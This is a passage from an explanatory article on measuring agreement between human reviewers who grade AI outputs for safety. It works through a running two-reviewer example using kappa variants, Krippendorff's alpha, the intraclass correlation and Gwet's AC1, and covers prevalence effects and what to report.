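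The company could go further and ignore disagreements that don't affect whether an output is delivered or held back. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of which actions language models tend to choose in nuclear crises, does something similar for choices about escalation. It counts a disagreement as 0 if the two actions are in the same tier of severity and as 1 if they are in different tiers. With two tiers, deliver and hold back, A and B's kappa would be 0.72. Giving some weight to disagreements within a tier lowers the coefficient to 0.65, because A and B had 64% as many of these as expected by chance, but only 28% as many disagreements between tiers.

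The exact weight matters less here than which disagreements are weighted heavily. A weight of 2 for disagreements that cross the delivery line would give 0.61, and a weight of 10 would give 0.69. These weights also assume less about the scale than step-counting weights do. They require each grade to lie on one side of the delivery line, but they don't require "suspect" to mean less harm than "blocked".

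### Why the weights should come first

van Oest advises researchers to choose their weights before collecting data, and warns that some may pick lenient weights to make agreement look higher than it is. The running table shows how much room there is for this. The next table raises the number of steps to different powers and applies the resulting costs to A and B's grades.

| Power | Cost of 1, 2 and 3 steps | Observed cost | Expected cost | Weighted kappa |
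|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.23 | 0.516 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1, 1.41, 1.73 | 0.24 | 0.649 | 0.63 |
| 1 (linear) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.858 | 0.71 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 1, 4, 9 | 0.29 | 1.729 | 0.83 |
| 3 (cubic) | 1, 8, 27 | 0.37 | 4.029 | 0.91 |

Higher powers would bring the figure as close to 1 as the company liked, because A never labels an output helpful when B labels it blocked, or the reverse. A company that chose its weights after looking at the table could report almost any weighted kappa from 0.55 upwards.

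Choosing weights in advance also makes the company decide which disagreements matter to it. According to van Oest, quadratic weights suit tasks where only major disagreements are a problem, and square-root weights suit those where even minor disagreements are serious. Linear weights are a reasonable default without a clear argument for another choice. The people who know what happens to a suspect output can choose the weights before grading starts, when they have less reason to favour a particular option.

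A company may only learn which disagreements are serious once labelling has begun. For example, it might discover that suspect outputs wait three days for a specialist, which makes a needless suspect grade a more serious error than anyone expected. It can use a small pilot to find problems like this, as long as it finalises the weights afterwards and leaves the pilot outputs out of the reported figure. If it finds another problem later, it can report the coefficient with both the original and the revised weights.

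The company should publish the weights with the result, and preferably the full table of grades. With the table, readers who think that crossing the delivery line should carry a weight of 10 can recalculate the coefficient. Van Oest provides a method for estimating a coefficient under other weights when the original data aren't available, but publishing the sixteen-cell table would make estimation unnecessary.

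### Three or more reviewers

With three reviewers, "agreement" can mean more than one thing. Suppose A and B call an output helpful and C calls it cautious. There is a majority but no consensus, and one of the three pairs matches. Vanbelle and colleagues note that averaging over pairs is the most common choice for unordered categories.

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two graders, so one option is to calculate it for A and B, A and C, and B and C, and then summarise the three results. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) does this with quadratic weights. If the separate results show that A and B agree well with each other but C has a low kappa with both, the company should find out how C reads the instructions. With ten reviewers, though, there are 45 pairs, and many may have few outputs in common.

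Fleiss' kappa puts all the reviewers into one calculation. If $m$ reviewers grade each output, and $n_{ij}$ of them give output $i$ the grade $j$, the share of matching pairs for that output is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1).$$

For the output with two helpful grades and one cautious grade, $P_i$ is $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/(3 \times 2) = 1/3$. Observed agreement is the average of $P_i$ over all outputs. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each grade's share of all grades given. The last step is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

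A and B together recorded 266 helpful, 66 cautious, 40 suspect and 28 blocked grades. Chance agreement from these pooled totals is 0.48435, compared with 0.4843 earlier, and Fleiss' kappa is again 0.55. The values are close because A and B use the grades at nearly the same rates. James notes that Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of grades for every output, which is hard to guarantee when reviewers fall ill, leave or skip a difficult case. The ordinary version also ignores the order of the grades, though weighted versions exist.

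### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, allows missing grades and can take account of order. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed it for content analysis, in which several people classify newspaper articles, broadcasts or speeches. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement:

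$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

This looks like weighted kappa, but it is calculated from a different table. Krippendorff pairs up the grades that each output received and enters every pair twice, once in each order. An output that A called helpful and B called cautious adds one to the helpful/cautious cell and one to the cautious/helpful cell. The table, which he calls a coincidence matrix, therefore doesn't record who gave which grade. For A and B, it contains all 400 grades.

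| | helpful | cautious | suspect | blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 240 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 266 |
| cautious | 22 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 66 |
| suspect | 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| blocked | 0 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| **Total** | 266 | 66 | 40 | 28 | 400 |

The calculation allows for missing grades. If an output has $m_u$ grades, each ordered pair counts as $1/(m_u - 1)$, so an output with three grades adds three to the total and an output with two grades adds two. For example, the output that A and B called helpful and C called cautious has six ordered pairs: two of helpful with helpful, two of helpful with cautious, and two of cautious with helpful. Each pair counts as a half, so each of the three cells gains 1. An output with only one grade has no pairs, so it is excluded.

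Write $o_{ck}$ for the entry in the cell for grades $c$ and $k$, $n_c$ for the total of grade $c$, $n$ for the grand total and $\delta_{ck}^2$ for the cost of a disagreement. Then

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{\sum_{c<k} o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2}{\sum_{c<k} n_c n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2}.$$

Each sum covers every pair of different grades once. In the nominal version, which ignores order, every disagreement costs 1. The top sum is then 22 + 4 + 12 + 8 = 46. The bottom sum adds the products of the totals, such as 266 × 66 for helpful and cautious, and comes to 41,252. So

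$$\alpha_{\text{nominal}} = 1 - 399 \times \frac{46}{41{,}252} = 0.56.$$

The small difference from Cohen's 0.55 comes from the factor $n - 1$, which corrects for sample size and matters less as the sample grows.

### When alpha and Cohen's kappa part ways

James describes nominal alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two reviewers with no missing grades. Hayes and Krippendorff say instead that, as samples grow, alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the two reviewers' grades to calculate chance agreement. A and B's table can't show which description is right, because pooling makes almost no difference when two reviewers use the grades at the same rates.

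Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give different values when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 outputs into pass and block. Both pass 30, both block 30, and the second reviewer blocks 40 that the first one passes, so observed agreement is 60%. Kappa uses each reviewer's own pass rate, 70% for the first and 30% for the second. Chance would then produce 58 disagreements, and kappa is $1 - 40/58 = 0.31$. Alpha pools the two reviewers' grades, of which half are pass and half are block. Chance would then produce about 50 disagreements, and alpha is 0.20.

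Hayes and Krippendorff count this against kappa, because the second reviewer's strictness is a source of unreliability but raises the coefficient. Vanbelle and colleagues, by contrast, prefer each reviewer's own rates when the same people grade everything, because the calculation can then allow for differences in style. They prefer pooled rates when different people grade different items.

The objection from Hayes and Krippendorff is convincing when labels decide what reaches users. If outputs go to whichever reviewer is free, a strict reviewer and a lenient one will treat the same user differently, and the measure of agreement should count that difference in full. Pooling also suits projects such as JudiBench, where two reviewers from a pool of five labelled each case. The first reviewer was not the same person throughout, so separate rates for a first and a second reviewer would not have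 described any one person's labelling.

### Ordinal alpha and its distances

For ordered grades, Krippendorff sets the distance between two grades by how often reviewers used those grades and the ones in between:

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2.$$

The formula is easier to understand if you line up all 400 grades from least to most worrying. The 266 helpful grades occupy places 1 to 266, with an average place of 133.5. The 66 cautious grades occupy places 267 to 332, with an average of 299.5. The distance between helpful and cautious is the difference between these averages, 166. The formula gives the same result, $266 + 66 - (266 + 66)/2 = 166$. The penalty for a disagreement between the two grades is the square of this distance.

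| Disagreement | Number | Distance | Cost of each | Share of total observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful / cautious | 22 | 166 | 27,556 | 72% |
| helpful / suspect | 4 | 219 | 47,961 | 23% |
| helpful / blocked | 0 | 253 | 64,009 | 0% |
| cautious / suspect | 12 | 53 | 2,809 | 4% |
| cautious / blocked | 0 | 87 | 7,569 | 0% |
| suspect / blocked | 8 | 34 | 1,156 | 1% |

Putting these costs into the formula gives

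$$\alpha_{\text{ordinal}} = 1 - 399 \times \frac{841{,}032}{1{,}493{,}515{,}200} = 0.78.$$

Surprisingly, the penalty for a disagreement between helpful and cautious is 166², more than three times the 87² for a disagreement between cautious and blocked. Reviewers who disagree between helpful and cautious would both let the user see the answer, whereas when they disagree between cautious and blocked, one would deliver it with a warning and the other thinks it must never go out. The first penalty is larger only because most outputs are helpful, so when all the grades are lined up in order, the average position of a helpful grade is far from that of a cautious one.

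The 12 disagreements between cautious and suspect account for only 4% of the observed weighted disagreement. If the expected weighted disagreement stayed the same, resolving all 12 would raise alpha from 0.775 to about 0.784, while resolving the 22 disagreements between helpful and cautious would raise it to about 0.94. A manager who wanted a higher alpha would therefore have a strong incentive to train reviewers to distinguish helpful from cautious, the distinction that matters least to users.

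Distances based on frequencies have the advantage that unused grades don't affect them. If the company inserted a new grade between suspect and blocked and nobody used it, counting steps would double the distance between suspect and blocked. Krippendorff's distance would stay at 34, because the new grade adds no ratings between them. This fits the principle that a coefficient should depend on the grades reviewers used. Krippendorff's distance also doesn't assume that the steps between grades are equal. But the distances change whenever the mix of outputs changes, so the same disagreement can count heavily in one month's batch and lightly in the next.

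A company that prefers different penalties can use its own in the same formula. With a penalty of 4 for disagreements that cross the delivery line and 1 for all others, alpha is 0.66, close to the weighted kappa of 0.65. This version still allows missing grades and any number of reviewers.

Published figures for "ordinal alpha" may not all use the same distance formula. The software package *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) has an ordinal option that treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart and squares the difference. On A and B's table it would give 0.83 instead of 0.78. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* prints Krippendorff's formula with a minus sign instead of a plus between the two frequencies in the final fraction. A program that followed that version would return 0.72 for the same grades. A report that gives an ordinal alpha should therefore name the software and state the distance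 formula.

Taking order into account usually raises alpha for the same reason it raises kappa. In an example by Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. They supplied 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76, because most ratings that disagreed were one step apart. In Krippendorff's worked example, with four observers, 12 items and seven missing values, nominal alpha is 0.743, ordinal alpha is 0.815 and interval alpha, which assumes equal steps, is 0.849.

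*Rating Roulette* (2025), which studies language models that contradict themselves when judging text, claims that ordinal distances often make alpha smaller. This can happen when most disagreements are large, as with weighted kappa, but it usually doesn't when reviewers share a rough sense of the scale.

Alpha has no simple formula for its margin of error, so Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the margin by resampling. Their five raters produced 239 pairs of ratings. A computer draws 239 pairs at random, with repeats allowed, calculates alpha, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. This interval applies to a wider set of articles only if the 40 articles were a fair sample of that set, and the same would be true of A and B's 200 outputs.

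### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation treats the grades as numbers and asks how much of their variance comes from the outputs. Grades vary partly because outputs differ, and partly because reviewers give the same output different grades. If $\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}$ is the variance from the first source and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance from the second, then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

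With the four grades coded from 1 to 4, the average squared difference between A's and B's grades is 0.29, which is the observed disagreement from quadratic kappa. Both reviewers contribute to that difference, so the error variance of a single grade is half of it, 0.145. An analysis of variance, the standard method for dividing variation among its sources, attributes a further 0.723 to differences between outputs. The intraclass correlation is $0.723/(0.723 + 0.145) = 0.83$.

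This matches quadratic kappa to two decimal places. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that the two are practically equivalent with more than about 20 items. About 83% of the variance in A and B's grades therefore reflects differences between outputs. This doesn't mean that 83% of the grades are correct, or that the reviewers agree on 83% of outputs. The share would be lower if the outputs differed much less from one another and the error stayed the same.

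James lists six forms of the intraclass correlation, which differ partly in how they treat the reviewers. A one-way model fits a project in which different people grade different outputs. The two-way models are for a fixed group that grades everything, and they treat the reviewers either as a sample from a larger population or as the only reviewers of interest. In the last case, the usual form measures consistency and ignores constant differences between reviewers. If B had always been exactly one step stricter than A, consistency would be perfect even though the two never agreed. Consistency would therefore be a poor measure for a company that acts on the grades themselves.

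The second choice is whether to report the reliability of one reviewer's grade or of an average. For A and B, reliability is 0.83 for a single grade and 0.91 for the average of their two grades, which is higher because their errors partly cancel out. The company can report 0.91 if it always averages two grades, but it should report 0.83 if one reviewer decides each case.

The intraclass correlation needs equal steps between grades. A score from 0 to 100 may come close to this, but the four example grades may not, so 0.83 is better evidence about the 1-to-4 coding than about how the reviewers judged harm.

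### Matching the coefficient to the design

The choice of coefficient depends on who graded which outputs, whether any grades are missing, and what the grades mean. All the values in the table come from the 200 outputs that A and B graded.

| Design | Suitable coefficient | Value for A and B | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed reviewers, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | each reviewer's totals |
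| Two fixed reviewers, ordered grades | weighted kappa | 0.71 linear, 0.83 quadratic | the weights, and when the company chose them |
| Two fixed reviewers, one boundary that matters most | weighted kappa with costs set for the purpose | 0.65 | the full table of costs |
| Three or more reviewers, the same number of grades per output, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 (applied to two reviewers) | the number of grades per output |
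| Any number of reviewers, some grades missing, unordered categories | nominal alpha | 0.56 | how many grades are missing, and why |
| Any number of reviewers, some grades missing, ordered grades | ordinal alpha, or alpha with the company's own costs | 0.78 ordinal, 0.66 own costs | the distance formula and the software |
| Numerical scores with equal steps | intraclass correlation | 0.83 for one grade, 0.91 for the average of two | the form, and whether it describes one grade or an average |

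## When an agreement coefficient misleads

Two reviewers can do equally good work on two batches of outputs and get very different kappas. Suppose each of them judges 90% of harmful outputs and 90% of harmless outputs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on an output if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree on 82% of outputs regardless of how many are harmful. But their kappa is 0.64 when half the outputs are harmful and 0.25 when 5% are.

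The table shows what they would do, on average, with 1,000 outputs. To flag an output is to call it harmful.

| Harmful outputs | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Chance agreement | Kappa | Flags that the other reviewer shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 410 | 180 | 410 | 50% | 0.64 | 82% |
| 20% | 170 | 180 | 650 | 62% | 0.53 | 65% |
| 5% | 50 | 180 | 770 | 76% | 0.25 | 36% |
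| 1% | 18 | 180 | 802 | 81% | 0.07 | 17% |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises. When 5% of the outputs are harmful, each reviewer passes 86% of them, and two people who passed 86% of outputs without reading any would already agree 76% of the time. The statistician Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives the general relationship. If both reviewers have accuracy $a$ and a share $r$ of the outputs is harmful,

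$$\kappa = \frac{(2a-1)^2\, r(1-r)}{(2a-1)^2\, r(1-r) + (1-P_o)/2}.$$

The product $r(1-r)$ is largest when half the outputs are harmful. It shrinks towards zero as harm becomes very rare or very common, and kappa shrinks with it.

Observed agreement stays constant here only because the reviewers are as good at recognising harmful outputs as harmless ones. Suppose instead they catch 70% of harmful outputs and pass 98% of harmless ones. As the share of harmful outputs falls from 50% to 5%, their observed agreement rises from 77% to 94%, while their kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The reviewers' accuracy has not changed, but a manager could conclude from observed agreement that they had improved, or from kappa that they had got worse.

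The lower kappa reflects a real change in the labels, as the last column of the table shows. The second reviewer shares 82% of the first one's flags when half the outputs are harmful, but only 36% when 5% are harmful. At 5%, just 45 of the 140 outputs that each reviewer flags are really harmful. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but anyone who trained a guard model on one reviewer's flags would be training it mostly on false alarms. Kappa describes the labels on a particular batch, so it can't serve as a general score for reviewers.

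*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example of this. It tested how safely Arabic language models respond to harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Two experts independently labelled 1,440 responses for safety, refusal and the variety of Arabic used in the reply. They agreed on the variety for 1,413 responses (98.12%), yet kappa was 0.419. After adjudication, 1,418 responses were in Modern Standard Arabic and 22 were in a regional variety.

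The published figures imply that chance would have produced about 46 disagreements, and the experts had 27. Those 27 are under 2% of the 1,440 responses, but they outnumber the 22 regional responses. The labels are good enough to show that the models nearly always reply in the standard language, but someone studying the regional replies would have good reason to doubt which responses were regional.

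### PABAK, AC1 and AC2

Several coefficients are meant to remove the effect of prevalence by calculating chance agreement differently. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of grades. With two grades this gives $2P_o - 1$, so the reviewers who agree on 82% of outputs score 0.64 in every row of the table. With more grades, the version in *SalamahBench* matches Bennett's S, which is 0.69 for A and B. PABAK depends only on observed agreement and the number of grades, so it adds no information to those two numbers.

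Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that a reviewer either knows the right grade or guesses, and that two reviewers agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the grades. With two grades, if $p$ is the average share of outputs that the two reviewers put in one of them, the estimate is $4p(1-p)$. This equals 1 when they use both grades equally often and 0 when they give every output the same grade. A guess matches the other reviewer's grade half the time, so chance agreement is half the estimate, or $2p(1-p)$.

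For $q$ grades, with $\pi_k$ as the average share of grade $k$, the formula becomes

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

The average shares for A and B are 66.5% helpful, 16.5% cautious, 10% suspect and 7% blocked. The sum is 0.5157, and dividing it by 3 gives a chance agreement of 0.172, compared with 0.484 for Cohen's kappa. AC1 is then

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.77 - 0.172}{1 - 0.172} = 0.72.$$

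AC2 is the version for ordered grades, with weights that give partial credit for near misses. For A and B, it is 0.86 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights, compared with 0.71 and 0.83 for weighted kappa. Coefficients in common use therefore range from 0.55 to 0.94 on the same 200 pairs of grades.

In *SalamahBench* the choice of coefficient even reverses the order of the labels. The table gives the experts' agreement before adjudication.

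| Label | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two classes | 85.83% | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Safety, three classes | 78.12% | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.701 |
| Refusal | 90.83% | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Variety of Arabic, six classes | 98.12% | 0.419 | 0.977 | 0.981 |

Kappa ranks the variety-of-Arabic label last for agreement, while AC1 ranks it first. The coefficients hardly differ for the two-class safety label because 42% of the responses were unsafe, so neither class dominated. They differ more for the three-class label and even more for refusals. When one class dominates a label and a paper reports only one coefficient, readers can't see how much the result depends on that choice.

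### Gwet and Krippendorff on rare labels

Gwet argues that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when nearly all items belong in one category. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, all of them positive. Each rater marks a few of the other seven negative, but never the same ones. Observed agreement is 94.4%, while Scott's pi, an older coefficient related to alpha, is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd, since the raters seem to agree very well. AC1 would be 0.94 for the same data. Xie (2013) also prefers AC1 to kappa, after comparing them on two raters' yes-or-no judgements.

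We can test AC1 by applying Gwet's own model to the reviewers with 90% accuracy. In this model, each reviewer knows the answer for 80% of outputs and guesses on the other 20%. At least one of the two reviewers guesses on 36% of outputs, and their labels match on half of those, so true chance agreement is 18%. The coefficient that AC1 is meant to estimate is therefore $(0.82 - 0.18)/(1 - 0.18) = 0.78$. AC1 itself is 0.76 when 5% of outputs are harmful, which is close, and 0.64 when half are, which is too low. This fits Gwet's claim that AC1 works well when a category is very rare or very common. AC1 therefore also varies with prevalence, but in the opposite direction from kappa.

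I would put less weight on this result than Gwet does, because it depends on how people guess. The model assumes that an unsure reviewer picks "harmful" half the time. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, discusses the same assumption in another coefficient and points out that it fails if conference reviewers know that most papers are rejected and adjust their judgements to match. A tired reviewer who knows that 95% of outputs are harmless will probably click "harmless" when in doubt. Two such reviewers would agree often without reading much, and AC1 would attribute most of that agreement to knowledge. The model also assumes that every grade that isn't a guess is correct, so it doesn't account for shared misunderstandings like the one about warfarin.

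Krippendorff defends the low values. In a 2013 reply, he imagines two doctors who test 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but not the same one, so they agree on 998 people, yet kappa, pi and alpha are all slightly below zero. Krippendorff thinks this is right because the doctors never agreed that anybody had the disease, and he calls such a test "totally unreliable". Gwet (2013) quotes and criticizes this reply in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*.

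Gwet replies that an agreement coefficient should be high when people agree, and that how well a test detects a rare disease is a separate question that needs a different study. He also reverses the example, so that nearly everybody has the disease and the doctors correctly identify the same 998 patients. The coefficients are still about zero, even though the test has done well on the people with the disease.

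Krippendorff (2011) argues more carefully, in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding*, that labels with little variation provide little evidence about whether the coding process is reliable. He proposes two measures of how much information the labels provide, to accompany alpha, and compares them to the power of a statistical test. On this view, the 998 matches show that both doctors usually say "healthy", and the two positive results are far too few to show whether either doctor can recognise the disease.

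This seems the better argument for safety labels, since the rare grade is usually the one the company most needs to get right. But it supports a weaker conclusion than "totally unreliable". A near-zero kappa from two positive results means the sample can't show whether the reviewers recognise harm, and the remedy is to find more harmful outputs. AC1 would be 0.998 for the two doctors, and a company that saw only that figure would have no reason to look for more.

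### Reviewers who use the grades at different rates

Besides low prevalence, a single coefficient can conceal that one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other. In the table for A and B, B gave the stricter grade in 24 of the 46 disagreements and A in the other 22. If B had given the stricter grade in all 46, with the same pairs of grades, B would have held back 42 outputs as suspect or blocked, and A would have held back 26.

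Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.554 to 0.559, the effect for which Hayes and Krippendorff criticize it. Alpha and AC1 would not change.

The company would also need a different remedy. Disagreements in both directions suggest that the outputs are hard to grade or that the rules are vague. If B is always stricter, B may have a different idea of where each grade starts, and one conversation might settle most of the 46 cases. The unequal totals would limit kappa too. If A called 146 outputs helpful and B called 120 helpful, with similar gaps for the other grades, they could match on at most 174 outputs, and kappa could not exceed 0.75. Publishing each reviewer's totals would show this kind of disagreement.

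### Agreement on each grade

The argument between Gwet and Krippendorff loses much of its force if the company reports agreement separately for each grade. For grade $k$, let $n_{kk}$ be the number of outputs that both reviewers put in that grade, and let $n_{k}^{A}$ and $n_{k}^{B}$ be the two reviewers' totals. The agreement specific to that grade is

$$P_k = \frac{2n_{kk}}{n_{k}^{A} + n_{k}^{B}}.$$

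Specific agreement for grade $k$ is the chance that, if you pick one instance of that grade at random, the other reviewer gave the same item the same grade. The two doctors have a specific agreement of 0.999 for "healthy", which illustrates Gwet's point, and 0 for "diseased", which illustrates Krippendorff's.

| Grade | Both reviewers | A's total | B's total | Specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
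| helpful | 120 | 134 | 132 | 0.90 |
| cautious | 16 | 32 | 34 | 0.48 |
| suspect | 8 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| blocked | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0.71 |

A and B agree well about helpful outputs and fairly well about blocked ones, but when one chooses suspect, the other usually chooses something else. The overall kappa of 0.55 doesn't describe their agreement on any of these grades well. If the company sends every suspect output to a specialist, most of the outputs in the specialist's queue would not be there if the other reviewer had graded them.

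Specific agreement is not corrected for chance, so it tends to be higher for common grades. Two people grading at random would reach about 0.66 for helpful but only 0.07 for blocked. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.71 for helpful, 0.38 for cautious, 0.33 for suspect and 0.69 for blocked when calculated for each grade against all the others. The reviewers therefore agree on blocked outputs about as well as on helpful ones, while agreement on the two middle grades remains weak.

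Merging the grades into two categories, deliver and hold back, hides that weakness. Kappa rises from 0.55 to 0.72, and specific agreement is 0.95 for deliver and 0.76 for hold back.

Kappa can be higher for a label with more classes, even when reviewers agree less often. For *SalamahBench*, two experts checked a random sample of 500 prompts. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.820. On the final label, which had twelve classes, they agreed only 91.0% of the time, but kappa rose to 0.888 because matches among twelve classes are less likely by chance. Abdelnasser and colleagues themselves warn against comparing kappas for labels with different numbers of classes.

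A single coefficient can also combine results from very different kinds of output. Artstein, writing about annotation in computational linguistics, warns that overall coefficients can hide variation caused by mixed data, difficult items or differences between annotators. As an extreme example, suppose A and B both grade the same 100 answers about housework and 100 about weapons. Each flags 10% of the housework answers and 90% of the weapons answers, choosing which ones at random. Their kappa is zero within each topic. Across all 200 answers, they both flag 82, both pass 82 and differ on 36, which gives a kappa of 0.64. These reviewers respond only to the topic, but their table is the same as one from reviewers who each judged 90% of the answers correctly, with independent errors, on a batch that was half harmful. Calculating agreement within each topic would reveal the difference.

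### Sampling error

The corrected formula gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.65 for A and B's kappa. A simpler formula that treats chance agreement as fixed gives a slightly wider interval, about 0.44 to 0.67. Quadrupling the sample to 800 outputs would roughly halve the width of either interval.

Rare grades make the interval much wider. If the two reviewers with 90% accuracy graded 200 outputs, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.75 if half were harmful and about 0.07 to 0.43 if only ten were. In *SalamahBench*, all the labels cover the same 1,440 responses, but the interval is 0.677 to 0.750 for the two-class safety label and 0.231 to 0.590 for the variety of Arabic.

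The figures for separate grades are even less certain. A or B graded only 18 of the 200 outputs "blocked", so a rough interval for their specific agreement of 0.71 runs from 0.50 to 0.86. The company can't tell from this sample whether its reviewers agree on blocked outputs only half the time or much more often.

These intervals also describe only A and B. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual formulas account for the choice of items but not the choice of raters. A company that employs 50 reviewers would need to know how much agreement varies between pairs, and it can't learn that from two people, however many outputs they grade. It would learn more by having ten pairs grade 80 outputs each than by having A and B grade 800.

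### Oversampling rare grades

Researchers can get more harmful outputs into a sample by looking for them. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose their 1,440 responses so that about half had been flagged by at least one guard model. As a result, 610 of the responses (42%) were unsafe, which was enough to test the guards. In the full set of responses from the same three models, the guard that best matched the experts flagged between 4% and 20%, depending on the model.

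The kappa of 0.714 for safety therefore applies only to the enriched sample. If the experts were equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, and just as accurate on an ordinary sample in which 10% of the responses were unsafe, Gwet's formula would give a kappa of about 0.48. The actual kappa might be higher, since an ordinary sample probably contains more responses that are plainly safe and easy to label.

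A company that knows how it chose its sample can estimate agreement on its ordinary traffic by weighting the outputs. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of outputs, and reviewers A and B both grade the same 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs as harmful or harmless.

| | Both say harmful | Only A | Only B | Both say harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged outputs | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 unflagged outputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

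In the unweighted sample, observed agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.76. Reweighting the sample to match ordinary traffic, where 5% of outputs are flagged, raises observed agreement to 97% but lowers kappa to 0.66.

The weighted figure depends heavily on two unflagged outputs, which account for about two-thirds of all the disagreement after weighting. If A and B had agreed on both, the weighted kappa would have been 0.85. With four such disagreements instead of two, split evenly, it would have been 0.53. Oversampling gives good evidence about how reviewers handle likely harm but rather poor evidence about the harm the classifier misses. The company should give both figures and say how it drew the sample.

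### The thresholds of Landis and Koch and of Krippendorff

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The most common scale comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a kappa up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. They offered these bands as benchmarks for discussing one example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, and said the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter in his textbook on content analysis. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800.

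Whether a coefficient counts as strong agreement can depend on the scale used to interpret it. In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) had four licensed clinicians rank artificial counselling sessions, and described the resulting alpha of 0.70 as strong agreement. By Krippendorff's rule, that value would support only tentative conclusions. Safety was one of five ranking criteria, so this alpha doesn't show how closely the clinicians agreed about safety.

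The choice of coefficient matters at least as much. For the grades from A and B, agreement is moderate by unweighted kappa, substantial by linear kappa or AC1, and almost perfect by quadratic kappa. Under Krippendorff's rule, ordinal alpha (0.78) is high enough for tentative conclusions, but nominal alpha (0.56) is not. The rating also depends on the batch. For the reviewers with 90% accuracy, it falls from substantial to fair when harmful outputs become rare. A company that had to reach 0.60 could therefore do so by changing the coefficient or the batch, without improving its labels.

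More fundamentally, neither scale accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. The same kappa might be high enough for sorting outputs by tone but far too low for deciding which instructions about poisons reach the public. No agreement threshold can detect a mistake that all the reviewers share.

James describes research that rejects fixed cut-offs for complex or subjective tasks and proposes comparing agreement with what a repeat of the same labelling task achieves. That would at least tell the company whether its reviewers do as well as others could. A more useful standard for a safety label would start from the decision to hold back or deliver an output. Of the 34 outputs that A would hold back, B would deliver eight, or 24%. The company can ask whether it could accept that, what the eight outputs contained and how much harm they might do. A "moderate" kappa doesn't help answer any of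 these questions.

A decision to stop double-labelling should also come with an estimated number of disagreements. After two experts agreed on 91.0% of the final labels in a sample of 500 prompts, Abdelnasser and colleagues had a single expert label each of the remaining 10,254. If the sample was typical, the other expert would have labelled about 920 of those prompts differently (plausible range 700 to 1,200). That may be acceptable for a benchmark, and single labelling saved nearly half the work. Readers can weigh 920 disputed prompts against that saving more easily than they can weigh a kappa of 0.888.

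### What to report

James recommends reporting who rated what, how common each label was, how much data was missing and how uncertain the coefficient is. For a graded safety label, the full table of paired grades is the most valuable addition. The rest of a report on A and B could fit in a few lines.

| Item | Report for A and B |
|---|---|
| Sample | 200 outputs, how the company chose them, and whether it sought out rare grades |
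| Reviewers | two, grading independently; no missing grades |
| Observed agreement | 77% (95% interval 71% to 82%) |
| Kappa | 0.55 unweighted (0.45 to 0.65); 0.71 with linear weights, if the company chose them in advance |
| Specific agreement | helpful 0.90, cautious 0.48, suspect 0.40, blocked 0.71 |
| Direction of disagreement | A stricter in 22 cases, B stricter in 24 |
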